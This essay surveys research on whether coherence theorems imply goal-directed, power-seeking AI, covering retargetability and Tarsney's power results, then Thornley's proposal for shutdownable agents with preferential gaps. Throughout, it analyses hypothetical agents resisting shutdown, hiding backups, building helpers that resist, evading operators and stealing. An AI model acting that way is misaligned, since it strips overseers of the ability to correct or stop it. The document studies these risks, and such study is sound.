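In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses something. You could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or with one that models the entire world, considers everything the robot might do, and picks whatever maximises the robot's peculiar utility function. The second program would be far longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, however, it is much easier to predict its moves by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

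Fernandez therefore calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. We should expect most such systems to try to survive and get more computing power, because you would do the same in their place with their goals.

Shah replied that many people, including several of his relatives, can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, yet they need not worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez also suggests a test that depends less on who is doing the modelling: whether the shortest program that predicts the system treats it as a utility maximiser. But applying either test to a proposed AI would require knowing a lot about how it behaves, and anyone who knew that could consider directly whether it would resist shutdown. The standard argument also needs most systems more intelligent than us to pass the test. Fernandez expects that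 they would, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

*I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, turns the idea into an empirical claim that highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways that a simple utility function can explain. This requires more than a simple policy (a rule for choosing actions). The twitching robot has a very simple policy of obeying the random number generator, but no simple utility function explains its behavior, because one that explains 300 of its twitches has to specify all 300.

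Limits on size exclude most of the behaviours that Shah's construction allows. An agent that saw one of two signals every second for 300 seconds, and responded to each possible history in an arbitrary way, would need a table with about 10^90 entries, which nobody could build. But the twitching robot and the agent that always picks "A" are easy to build, so size limits alone do not rule out every agent without goals. According to the LessWrong comment, the usual coherence arguments do not establish its claim about simple utility functions, but someone might be able to modify them so that they do.

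Vanessa Kosoy, who also studies AI alignment, agreed in a review of Shah's argument that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour. But Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Kosoy still expects goal-directed agents, arguing that some jobs require them. Protecting the world from dangerous AI, for example, would take sophisticated long-term plans, and an agent that can make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

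Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes without trying to gain power. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within the map its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model will imply that resources and survival are useful. This seems right, but it shows only that the system could work out that power is useful. Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue applies here too. For example, a planner might hand its plan to a person and stop. Kosoy doubts that this is much of a safeguard, because a person who blindly follows a plan they cannot understand is little more than an extension of the AI.

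### Values that attach only to the end

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell agree that coherence is trivial if an agent can value anything, including its own actions, so they specify in advance what the agent values. In their model, it values only the state of the world at some final time, and earlier events matter only as ways of reaching that state.

Imagine a robot in a house with three rooms. It can get from any room to any other in a minute, only its location after ten minutes matters, and it always stays wherever someone puts it. When it starts in the first room, it could go to either of the others but doesn't, so if its behaviour is optimal, the first room must be at least as good as both of them. The same is true of the second and third rooms, so all three must be equally good. Coherence therefore rules out explaining the robot's behaviour as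 the pursuit of a particular final location.

The general result is that if an agent sometimes heads for one final state and sometimes for another when both are within reach, its behaviour can be optimal only if the two states have the same value. If a chain of such inconsistencies links all the final states, the behaviour is optimal only for an agent that does not care how things end. If no such chain exists, the behaviour is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal. The proof involves no traders or money pumps, and a version of it works for agents that are only approximately optimal. The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of the world and knows exactly what each action will do.

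The restriction to final states is essential. If the robot could also earn points along the way, a point for every minute spent sitting still would make its behaviour optimal at once. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence has content when an agent is trying to affect things far away from its present action, in time or in space. (They also treat an inconsistent choice as a sign that two states are equally valuable. A robot with preferential gaps between the rooms might stay put as well, without being indifferent.)

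Readers soon noticed that the theorem becomes trivial again if the final state records how the agent got there. Suppose an agent picks prize room A when it enters a building by the front door and prize room B when it enters by the side door, although it could reach either room both times. These choices are inconsistent if the only outcomes are A and B. But if the final state includes a record of which door the agent used, "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different outcomes, and the choices are consistent. In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth accepted the closely related point that the theorem is empty if no two paths ever lead to the same state. This may not matter much in practice, because different routes often lead to states that nobody can tell apart.

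Another reader asked why anyone should expect a superintelligent AI to care about the kinds of outcome that make the theorem non-trivial. Wentworth gave two reasons. Developers will train systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about resources and can easily measure them. And a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising utility over distant things. The reader accepted that long-term planners are more worrying, but still thought that having some preferences about resources was very different from relentlessly maximising them.

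### The premise about outcomes

Training could give an AI the concern for outcomes that the coherence theorems don't guarantee. If developers grade an AI on results, training will tend to remove an overwhelming preference for some exact series of twitches, just as it tends to remove inconsistencies that lower the score. After a lot of this training, a system probably cares about outcomes to some extent. Shah doesn't dispute this kind of argument. He expects people to build goal-directed systems, and he came to think this more likely as deep reinforcement learning (training large neural networks by reward) began to look like a plausible route to very capable AI. He objects to presenting the danger as a consequence of mathematics when it depends on what people build and how they train it.

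Shah's argument therefore changes little for anyone who already thought that powerful AI will care about the future state of the world. But it shows that the standard argument fails as it stands, because that argument tries to get from avoiding dominated strategies to seeking power without this assumption. The replies succeed only to the extent that they put the assumption back.

Incoherent agents are not necessarily safe. Shah's construction also works on the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences, who becomes coherent if the outcomes are whole histories of cups and payments. We can therefore predict little about what an agent will do from the label "incoherent" until someone specifies the outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach Off, X, Y and Z, and prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but prefers all three to Off. No utility function over those four states fits its preferences, and it may never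 settle on X, Y or Z, but it will still refuse to shut down if given the choice.

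## The case that power is useful even to agents that are not coherent

Someone with cyclic preferences among coffees still has a good reason to look both ways before crossing the road, because they have to be alive to drink any of them. Many people who worry about power-seeking AI think the same is true of machines. An agent that cares at all about what happens in the world can usually influence it more if it survives and has options, whether or not any single utility function fits its preferences. Someone who believes this can accept that coherence alone predicts nothing (a utility function over histories can reward any behaviour), and can doubt that capable agents will ever become coherent.

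In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". In a 2025 essay, he listed what an AI would need before it sought power as part of a longer plan. It has to be able to make and compare plans, and those plans have to drive what it does. It has to consider gaining power as an option. It must care about some outcomes "at least a little", and over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computers but have no time to break into them. Finally, its later behaviour has to be consistent enough to carry out the plan.

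Only the last of these is a kind of coherence, and it is much weaker than the four axioms. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album could carry out a careful plan to steal both. An agent with shifting drives might do worse, because if it saves for a second computer under one drive and spends the savings an hour later under another, it never gets the computer. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default, because companies want systems that can run an experiment or work on a program for a week.

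*Against Instrumental Convergence*, an online essay, objects that the idea rests on a false premise, that agents must have goals. The essay accepts that maximisers of most utility functions would try to survive and gather resources, but holds that most possible minds are not utility maximisers in the usual sense. Like Shah's argument, this is a reason not to predict power-seeking from intelligence alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an agent would seek power if it has goals but is inconsistent about them. The share of possible minds that have goals is also weak evidence about the minds that companies choose to build.

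### Swapping the labels on a goal

Turner's earlier counts, in which most rankings favoured staying on, assumed that agents always do what is best by their own rankings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In one of their examples, a simplified game of Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal gives one of these three outcomes a utility of 10, another 5 and the last 0. As with Off, X and Y, a Pac-Man who maximises utility goes right under four of the six ways of assigning the numbers, because he goes left only when death is worth 10.

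Turner and Tadepalli noticed that this count does not depend on maximising. It depends on a property they call retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from death to survival if one fixed swap of labels turns every goal that makes the rule favour death into a goal that makes it favour survival. For the maximiser, exchanging the utilities of death and the cherry will do. Two different goals can never become the same goal after the same swap, so each goal that favours death has its own partner that favours survival. The goals that favour survival must therefore be at least as numerous. Exchanging death with the apple gives each goal a second partner, and the two sets of partners never overlap. In general, if *n* such swaps are available,

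number of variants favouring survival ≥ *n* × number of variants favouring death.

In these results, "most" refers to the variants of a goal made by shuffling its values among the outcomes, as in Turner's earlier counts, with ties left out. The inequality has to hold whatever goal one starts with. Even so, if developers somehow always produced the two variants that favour death, the theorem would still be true and every Pac-Man would go left.

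A satisficer chooses at random among all the options that are good enough. Suppose good enough means a utility of at least 3. If death is worth 0, only the cherry and the apple qualify, so Pac-Man survives. If death is worth 5 or 10, death and one of the fruits qualify, and he has an even chance of each. He is therefore more likely to survive than to die in two of the six variants, and equally likely in the other four. A caption in the paper gives the share of variants that favour survival as two-thirds for every rule it tabulates, but for this satisficer it is one-third. His average chance of survival over the six variants is two-thirds.

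More variants favour survival than death whatever the threshold, though the number varies. If only a 10 is good enough, the satisficer behaves like the maximiser, and four variants favour survival. If everything is good enough, it picks one of the three outcomes at random, so it has a two-thirds chance of surviving in all six variants. A satisficer meets the condition because its choice depends only on the utilities of the outcomes, so if death and the cherry swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being the result.

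The same is true of any agent whose choices depend only on expected utilities, including one that picks the worst option and one that usually picks the best but sometimes makes a mistake. Designers cannot remove the tendency just by making an AI aim for less than the highest score.

Having more options is not always enough, though. Suppose Pac-Man could not choose his fruit and could only tilt the odds, to 70% cherry and 30% apple or the other way round. Going right would still offer two options, and going left would offer only death. But if the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, survival is worth at most 7 when death is worth 9, and at most 6.3 when death is worth 10. Four of the six ways to assign these utilities therefore favour death. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems exclude such cases by requiring that the larger set of options contain relabelled copies of the smaller one. Certain death can be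 relabelled as a certain cherry, but not as a 70% chance of one.

Some agents, such as one that always goes left whatever its goal, are not retargetable. The result also doesn't cover an agent that acts at random, such as the robot that only twitches. A Pac-Man who pressed buttons at random would probably die early, while one who picked a final outcome at random and steered towards it would usually have to survive first. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

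An agent may also be too incompetent for its goal to matter. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. The early reinforcement learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the items' value cannot get it to go anywhere else. An algorithm that explores well could learn to fetch a sword from another room if swords were valuable enough. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train a system for many tasks. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies their definitions to an algorithm that learns the best behaviour on its training data.

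All of these agents have a utility function, even if they use it badly. But an agent can be retargetable without one. The definition requires only a parameter whose labels can be swapped, such as a set of incomplete or cyclic preferences.

A Pac-Man might prefer one of the three outcomes to a second and have a preferential gap between the third and each of the others. If he chooses at random among the outcomes to which he prefers no other, he always survives in the two of the six variants where death is the less preferred outcome of the ranked pair. In the other four, he has an even chance of surviving. The satisficer has the same chances of survival.

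We can extend the example to cyclic preferences by adding a pear to the outcomes. Pac-Man now prefers each of three outcomes to the next in a circle, ranks the fourth below them all, and picks at random from the circle. There are eight variants, since any of the four outcomes can be at the bottom and the circle can run in either direction. He never dies in the two variants that put death at the bottom, and he has a one-third chance of dying in the other six, so he is more likely to survive than to die in every variant.

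### More lotteries to choose from

In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries over final outcomes. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by giving it a random utility function. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, every utility function is possible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. If two options are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

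In the simplest case, one position offers everything another does and something more. For example, one café sells only tea, and a second sells tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee will choose the second, while one that prefers tea is indifferent and tosses a coin. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent has a 3/4 chance of choosing the second café. Tarsney proves that in cases like this, a random agent is always more likely than not to choose the larger set of options.

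Sometimes the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that whatever the agent was going to do, it could now make any outcome it chooses slightly more probable. Tarsney proves that a random agent will then choose more power with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk to get it. More money or computing power might come close to meeting this condition.

Survival is a special case of this argument. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. A surviving agent can also do nothing, so (with some idealisation) it has every option a destroyed agent has, and usually more. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

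In real choices, one set of options rarely contains the other. Training as a lawyer, for example, opens some careers and closes others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner does. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second. The agent is strictly more likely to choose the first set if that set extends beyond the copy in every direction.

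Tarsney proves that no single measure can rank every pair of positions by power and predict which one a random agent would tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and will get one of the other nine with equal probability. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

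An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth. In the first position it would rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might assign a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It would get only 1/9 in the first position but 3/12 in the second. Which position a random agent tends to choose therefore depends on whether most goals are easy or hard to satisfy, and we can't tell which without knowing more about the agents' goals. Any complete ranking by power must put one position above the other or call them equal, so it would be wrong about some populations of agents.

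This limits what anyone can predict, but it matters less when an agent might gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every utility function, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Power that falls slightly short is nearly as attractive, though an agent may still turn it down if getting it would require large sacrifices or if the agent expects to be very happy without it. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody has much chance of controlling everything, pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks we can learn relatively little from his results about agents in such a world.

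An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is deferential enough to accept whatever any of the others suggests, then each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises only when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

All of this depends on Tarsney's assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, which he makes despite doubting the usual argument for it. His theorems therefore do not directly cover agents whose preferences have gaps or cycles.

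### When two utility functions have to agree

The following illustration uses an agent with two utility functions, which prefers one plan to another only when both functions rank it higher. It may follow any plan unless it prefers another that is available. If it survives, it can bring about outcome A, worth 10 on the first function and 2 on the second, or outcome B, worth 2 on the first and 10 on the second. The functions disagree about A and B, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. Shutdown is worth 0 on both functions. Surviving has a cost of *c*, perhaps the effort of hiding a backup copy, which reduces both scores by the same amount:

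- survive and bring about A: (10 − *c*, 2 − *c*)
- survive and bring about B: (2 − *c*, 10 − *c*)
- survive and toss a fair coin between A and B: (6 − *c*, 6 − *c*)
- shut down: (0, 0)

If *c* is less than 2, both functions rank A above shutdown, so the agent cannot accept shutdown without going against its own preferences. If *c* is 4, A scores 6 on one function and −2 on the other, so the functions disagree about whether A is better than shutdown. They also disagree about B. But the coin toss between A and B scores 2 on both functions, so an agent that can randomise must still resist. No other mixture scores higher on both functions, so once *c* reaches 6 the agent may either shut down or survive. Above 10 it prefers to shut down. An agent with only the first function would choose A and resist shutdown for any *c* up to 10.

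| Cost of surviving | Two functions, no randomising | Two functions, with randomising | First function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Must resist shutdown | Must resist shutdown | Must resist shutdown |
| Between 2 and 6 | May do either | Must resist shutdown | Must resist shutdown |
| Between 6 and 10 | May do either | May do either | Must resist shutdown |
| Above 10 | Prefers shutdown | Prefers shutdown | Prefers shutdown |

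The gap makes the agent less determined to survive, but not indifferent to survival. Because the agent may do either, anyone who needs it to shut down can't rely on it to do so. The result depends on both functions ranking shutdown below A and B, and some researchers propose giving agents preferential gaps that involve shutdown itself.

A coherent agent never has a reason to refuse a free extra option, since it can ignore it. An agent with gaps in its preferences may see no value in a free option that would help it. Suppose surviving carries a penalty of 4 and leads only to A, and the agent has no preference between that and shutdown. Then B becomes available with no added penalty. If the agent compares shutdown with A and B separately, it still has no preference, so the new option makes no difference. If it evaluates whole plans, it will find that surviving and tossing a coin between A and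 B is better than shutdown, and it will insist on surviving. It has to decide before the coin lands. If it already knew that the toss would give it A, it would be comparing 6 and −2 with shutdown's two zeros, and would again have no preference.

For agents that evaluate whole plans, Tarsney's strongest result extends to most pairs of utility functions. Suppose more power would expand the agent's options in every direction. Then for any plan the agent could follow without the extra power, having it would make available a slightly different plan that does better on both functions, unless every gain on one is a loss on the other. So the agent should choose the extra power even though its preferences have gaps, just as two business partners who disagree about what to buy can agree that they want more money.

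### Going in circles and staying on

An agent with cyclic preferences might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefer all three to shutdown. Like the agent that might never settle on X, Y or Z, it will resist shutdown if resisting doesn't require it to give up too much.

It may nevertheless be bad at surviving. Suppose it has A and 10 units of money, and someone is going to try to switch it off in a week. Stopping them will cost 5 units. Before then, a trader with a money pump takes it round the circle twice, at 1 unit a trade. The agent has A again but only 4 units, and can no longer afford to protect itself. Its preference for survival is as strong as ever. (The trader is making 3 units a lap and might prefer to keep it running.)

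An agent with foresight would avoid this simple pump too, and the pump only drains agents whose preference cycles involve things that somebody else can offer them. Cyclic preferences are therefore unreliable protection against a power-seeking AI, because they may leave it poor without making it willing to shut down.

The answer changes if shutdown is part of the cycle. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to shutdown, and shutdown to A. If it has A, it will shut down when asked. If it has B, it will refuse, but an operator could first offer it A in exchange for B and then ask again. An agent that looked ahead would foresee this and keep B. As with the gaps, whether the agent resists shutdown depends on where shutdown falls in its preferences, which we can't work out just from knowing that they are cyclic.

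### Would the agent actually do it?

The examples with preference gaps and cycles support what Thorstad calls *goal realisation*, the claim that things like power would help agents with many different goals. They also support *goal pursuit*, the claim that agents would actually seek those things, when survival requires little sacrifice and nothing else is at stake. But something else usually is at stake, as it is when Thorstad refuses to rob a bank.

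Carlsmith makes a similar point with an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company. She would have to lie, she might go to prison, and even if she got away with it she would have to leave her old life behind. Suppose, just for illustration, that she values her present life at 60 and prison at 0. A successful theft would be worth 100, less 20 for the lying and stealing. With an even chance of success, the theft has an expected value of

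(0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 0) = 40,

so she goes on doing her job. She has an incentive to steal, but not a sufficient one. If her chance of success rose to 90%, the value would be 72 and she would steal the money. Whether an AI seeks power may likewise depend as much on its opportunities as on its goals.

Thorstad argues that theorems about most variants of a goal do not settle the matter either. He imagines replacing the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can move around freely, counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of theorem implies that most variants favour going there. Either this would work, giving developers an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad is sympathetic to the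 second answer, which implies that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

It is also not obvious that an agent could easily have had a shuffled version of its goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more variants that favour crime. None of this makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad also thinks a superintelligent system could learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. Training may still produce the wrong values, but counting variants cannot show that it will.

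Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no, because the point was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by such instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power.

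Preferential gaps complicate Thorstad's comparison with the bank robbery. Suppose an AI has one utility function for its task and another for human welfare. Seizing power scores 100 on the first and −50 on the second, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. If the AI added the two scores, it would seize power. If it gave welfare three times the weight, the total would be −50 and it would not. But if it prefers an option only when both functions favor it, it has no preference between the two, so its concern for people allows it to do nothing but does not stop it from seizing power.

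*Catastrophic goal pursuit*, Thorstad's term for seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently, requires still more. An AI that wanted slightly too many people to drink green tea would have a misaligned goal, but it would have little need to take over the world to achieve it. Carlsmith thinks the case for catastrophe is simplest when an AI could take over very easily and in many ways, because it would then have little reason to fear failure and could choose a method it had few objections to. Even then, it would have to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative. Thorstad points out that most people don't find ruling the world appealing, even setting aside their poor chances of success.

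## The case that incomplete preferences can remove the incentive to resist shutdown

An agent with preferential gaps will still resist shutdown if the gaps all lie between outcomes that it prefers to shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes placing the gaps between early and late shutdown, so that the agent would have no preference between the two but would still care a great deal about what it achieves before it shuts down.

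### Why agents with complete preferences care about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't interfere with its off-switch because it has no information that the switch exists. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design that gives an agent a negative reward everywhere except in shutdown, where the reward is zero. That agent is fairly safe, but it shuts itself down at the first opportunity and does no work.

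Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and it could interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It will lower the chance if it prefers to keep running and raise it if it prefers to shut down. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions. Five of them are fairly modest. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead, have transitive preferences, and prefer a higher chance of whatever it prefers. The sixth is that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.

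If an agent's preferences are complete, making it indifferent to the shutdown button is a fragile solution, because slightly improving one of two tied outcomes breaks the tie. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It prefers four facts in a short run to three in a short run, so by transitivity it also prefers four in a short run to three in a long one. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

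A preferential gap between two options remains when one of them is slightly improved, so an agent with such gaps could lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still want as many facts as possible in a run of either length.

An agent may tamper even though tampering takes time and resources. Designers could discourage this by making the agent impatient, but a useful agent must be willing to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and considers shutting down a day earlier no better or worse than running for a final day and finding nothing. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 facts today and shutting down tonight. It will therefore give up everything it could have found today to make sure that it is still running tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

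Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley thinks this can be only part of the solution, because nobody could be confident that the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour from its operators, persuade them not to press the button, or build a decoy. It might also meet an opportunity so much better than any in training that it tampers despite its dislike.

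### Gaps between short lives and long ones

The proofs about ties and patience both assume completeness. Thornley suggests giving up this condition by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent and everything it does until it shuts down, and its length is the time before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined by behaviour here, so an agent that chooses at random between two options counts as having no preference between them.

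It seems that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one might choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world can never choose its lifespan with certainty. Resisting makes a long life more likely and allowing shutdown makes it less likely, but either could happen whatever the agent does. An agent that gave some lifespan a probability of exactly zero could never revise that estimate, whatever evidence it saw, and would bet everything it had against that lifespan for no gain. A competent agent therefore gives each of the same lifespans at least a small probability under every option, so it is choosing between two mixtures of short and long lives.

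Suppose an ice cream shop is giving away a free scoop and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. You have no preference among the flavours on the wheel. If the seller offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar, you turn the offer down, because you would be paying to swap one outcome for another that you don't prefer. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, partly because training will encourage it. A robot that bribed a barista to hand it the right-hand cup of coffee instead of an identical left-hand one would be wasting its user's money.

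The argument then goes as follows:

1. Training gives the agent no preference between trajectories of different lengths. With three further conditions (one is that its preferences contain no cycles), it also has no preference between a lottery over short trajectories and a lottery over long ones.
2. Delaying shutdown moves probability from short trajectories to long ones.
3. A competent agent doesn't pay to move probability between things when it has no preference between them.
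4. So the agent doesn't pay to delay shutdown.

Thornley calls the resulting property Neutrality. A neutral agent compares two options separately for each lifespan it might have. If one option is at least as good for every lifespan and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, no matter how much the options differ in the probability of each lifespan.

### Declining to pay for a longer life

Suppose training has gone wrong, and an agent cares only about making paperclips. Its operators want to shut it down. It can let them, or it can use up one paperclip's worth of effort to make an early shutdown much less likely. In Thornley's example, the totals are:

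| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would compare

- allow: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2
- resist: (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8

and resist. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows shutdown. It would do the same if a late shutdown brought a million extra paperclips, as long as resisting still cost one paperclip in each column.

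This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should still pay, because paying makes the windscreen much more likely to survive. Thornley answers that you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed one, whereas the agent has no preference between two paperclips with a late shutdown and one paperclip with an early shutdown. The agent therefore loses nothing, by its own standards, if it ignores how its choices affect the odds of an early or late shutdown.

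The guarantee applies only if the agent has to give up something it values in order to resist. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that could have gone into making paperclips. People can also make resisting less attractive by giving the agent a dislike of tampering. Even a weak and patchy dislike may be enough here, because the agent gets nothing it wants in return for overcoming it, whereas we couldn't rely on such a dislike to restrain an ordinary agent.

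### What a neutral agent would still do

A neutral agent doesn't mind how long it runs, but it still wants to achieve as much as possible in whatever time it has. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's bank account today, or invest today and add $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Investing is worse if it shuts down tonight and better if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley therefore derives a stronger property, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further conditions. An agent with this property chooses option X over option Y whenever

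u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … > u₁(Y) + u₂(Y) + …,

where u₁(X) is the expected utility of X if the agent has the shortest possible lifespan, u₂(X) is its expected utility if it has the next shortest, and so on. The probabilities of the lifespans don't appear. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

Such an agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although its beliefs may be accurate. A person who acted as if they couldn't affect when they would die would still save money and train for a career. The agent likewise still has an instrumental incentive to gather money, computers and influence whenever these would help it within its possible lifespans. The proposal removes self-preservation from Bostrom's list of things that are useful for almost any goal, but most of the others remain.

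Neutrality can also make the agent reckless. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running. Stealing gives it a 99% chance of shutting down tonight, while working gives it a 1% chance. The user can expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing brings in more money both if it shuts down tonight ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley's answer is that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law, as many times as necessary. That is a good answer for petty theft, but not for harm that nobody can undo.

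A neutral agent might also prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only off-switch because the site is convenient. Thornley therefore recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down. The agent might also build helper agents that resist shutdown. Exact copies of the agent would be neutral, and Thornley expects that making capable helpers that are not neutral would take a training process that people could notice.

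Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a neutral robot will still avoid being hit by cars. Suppose a litter-collecting robot knows that it will receive the signal at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units or being hit by a car and collecting none, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap, it collects 3. The signal arrives at the fifth step even if the robot is hit, so all these outcomes have the same length, and the robot waits because it collects more on average. The guarantee covers only shutdown by the signal, so by the same reasoning the robot might defend itself against an operator who pulled out its battery without sending the signal.

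Another problem arises if surviving would teach the agent something about itself. It might reason that if it resisted shutdown and survived, it must be powerful, and could expect to make ten paperclips instead of two. Resisting then looks better than not resisting, given that the agent survives, and Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley points out that surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only slightly. In the paper's example, this slight resistance raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

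### Do the gaps survive deployment?

Once the agent is deployed, an observer might never see the gaps in its preferences. During training, people offer it choices between definite lifespans, and it shows its lack of preference by choosing at random. In deployment, all its options are mixtures of the same lifespans, and an agent with Neutrality+ has complete preferences over those mixtures. The gaps would still be the reason the agent ignored the odds of an early shutdown.

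Nor would the agent be coherent, because it violates independence. Thornley illustrates the trouble this causes with an agent that makes $1 on each of its first two days and then depends on the toss of a coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent will make nothing on the third day and shut down on the fourth. If it lands tails, the agent will probably shut down on the third day, but if it survives it will make $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. (The paper's text has the robot act on heads, but its numbers require tails.)

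Either way, the agent makes $2 if it shuts down on the third day. If it shuts down on the fourth, it can expect

- without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50
- with the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = $3.33

The robot makes a long life more likely to be a lucrative one. The agent therefore builds it if it is free, even though the agent would refuse to pay for resistance once it had seen the coin land. With lifespans weighted equally, as here, the agent would build the robot if it cost less than about 42 cents on the first day, but not if it cost $1. Thornley thinks such schemes will usually be too expensive to be worthwhile, and that when they are not, the agent will choose the cheapest version and not try to hide it. Whether violations like this must cost an agent money, and whether it would rewrite its preferences to remove them, are separate disputes.

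### Training agents to be neutral

Deployment also raises a practical question, which is whether neutrality learned in simple choices will carry over to complicated ones. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward for teaching it and tried it on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and on run *i* a coin of value *c* earns it

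λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here *n* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is how many lengths are available, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* stops long runs from earning a higher reward just because they contain more coins.

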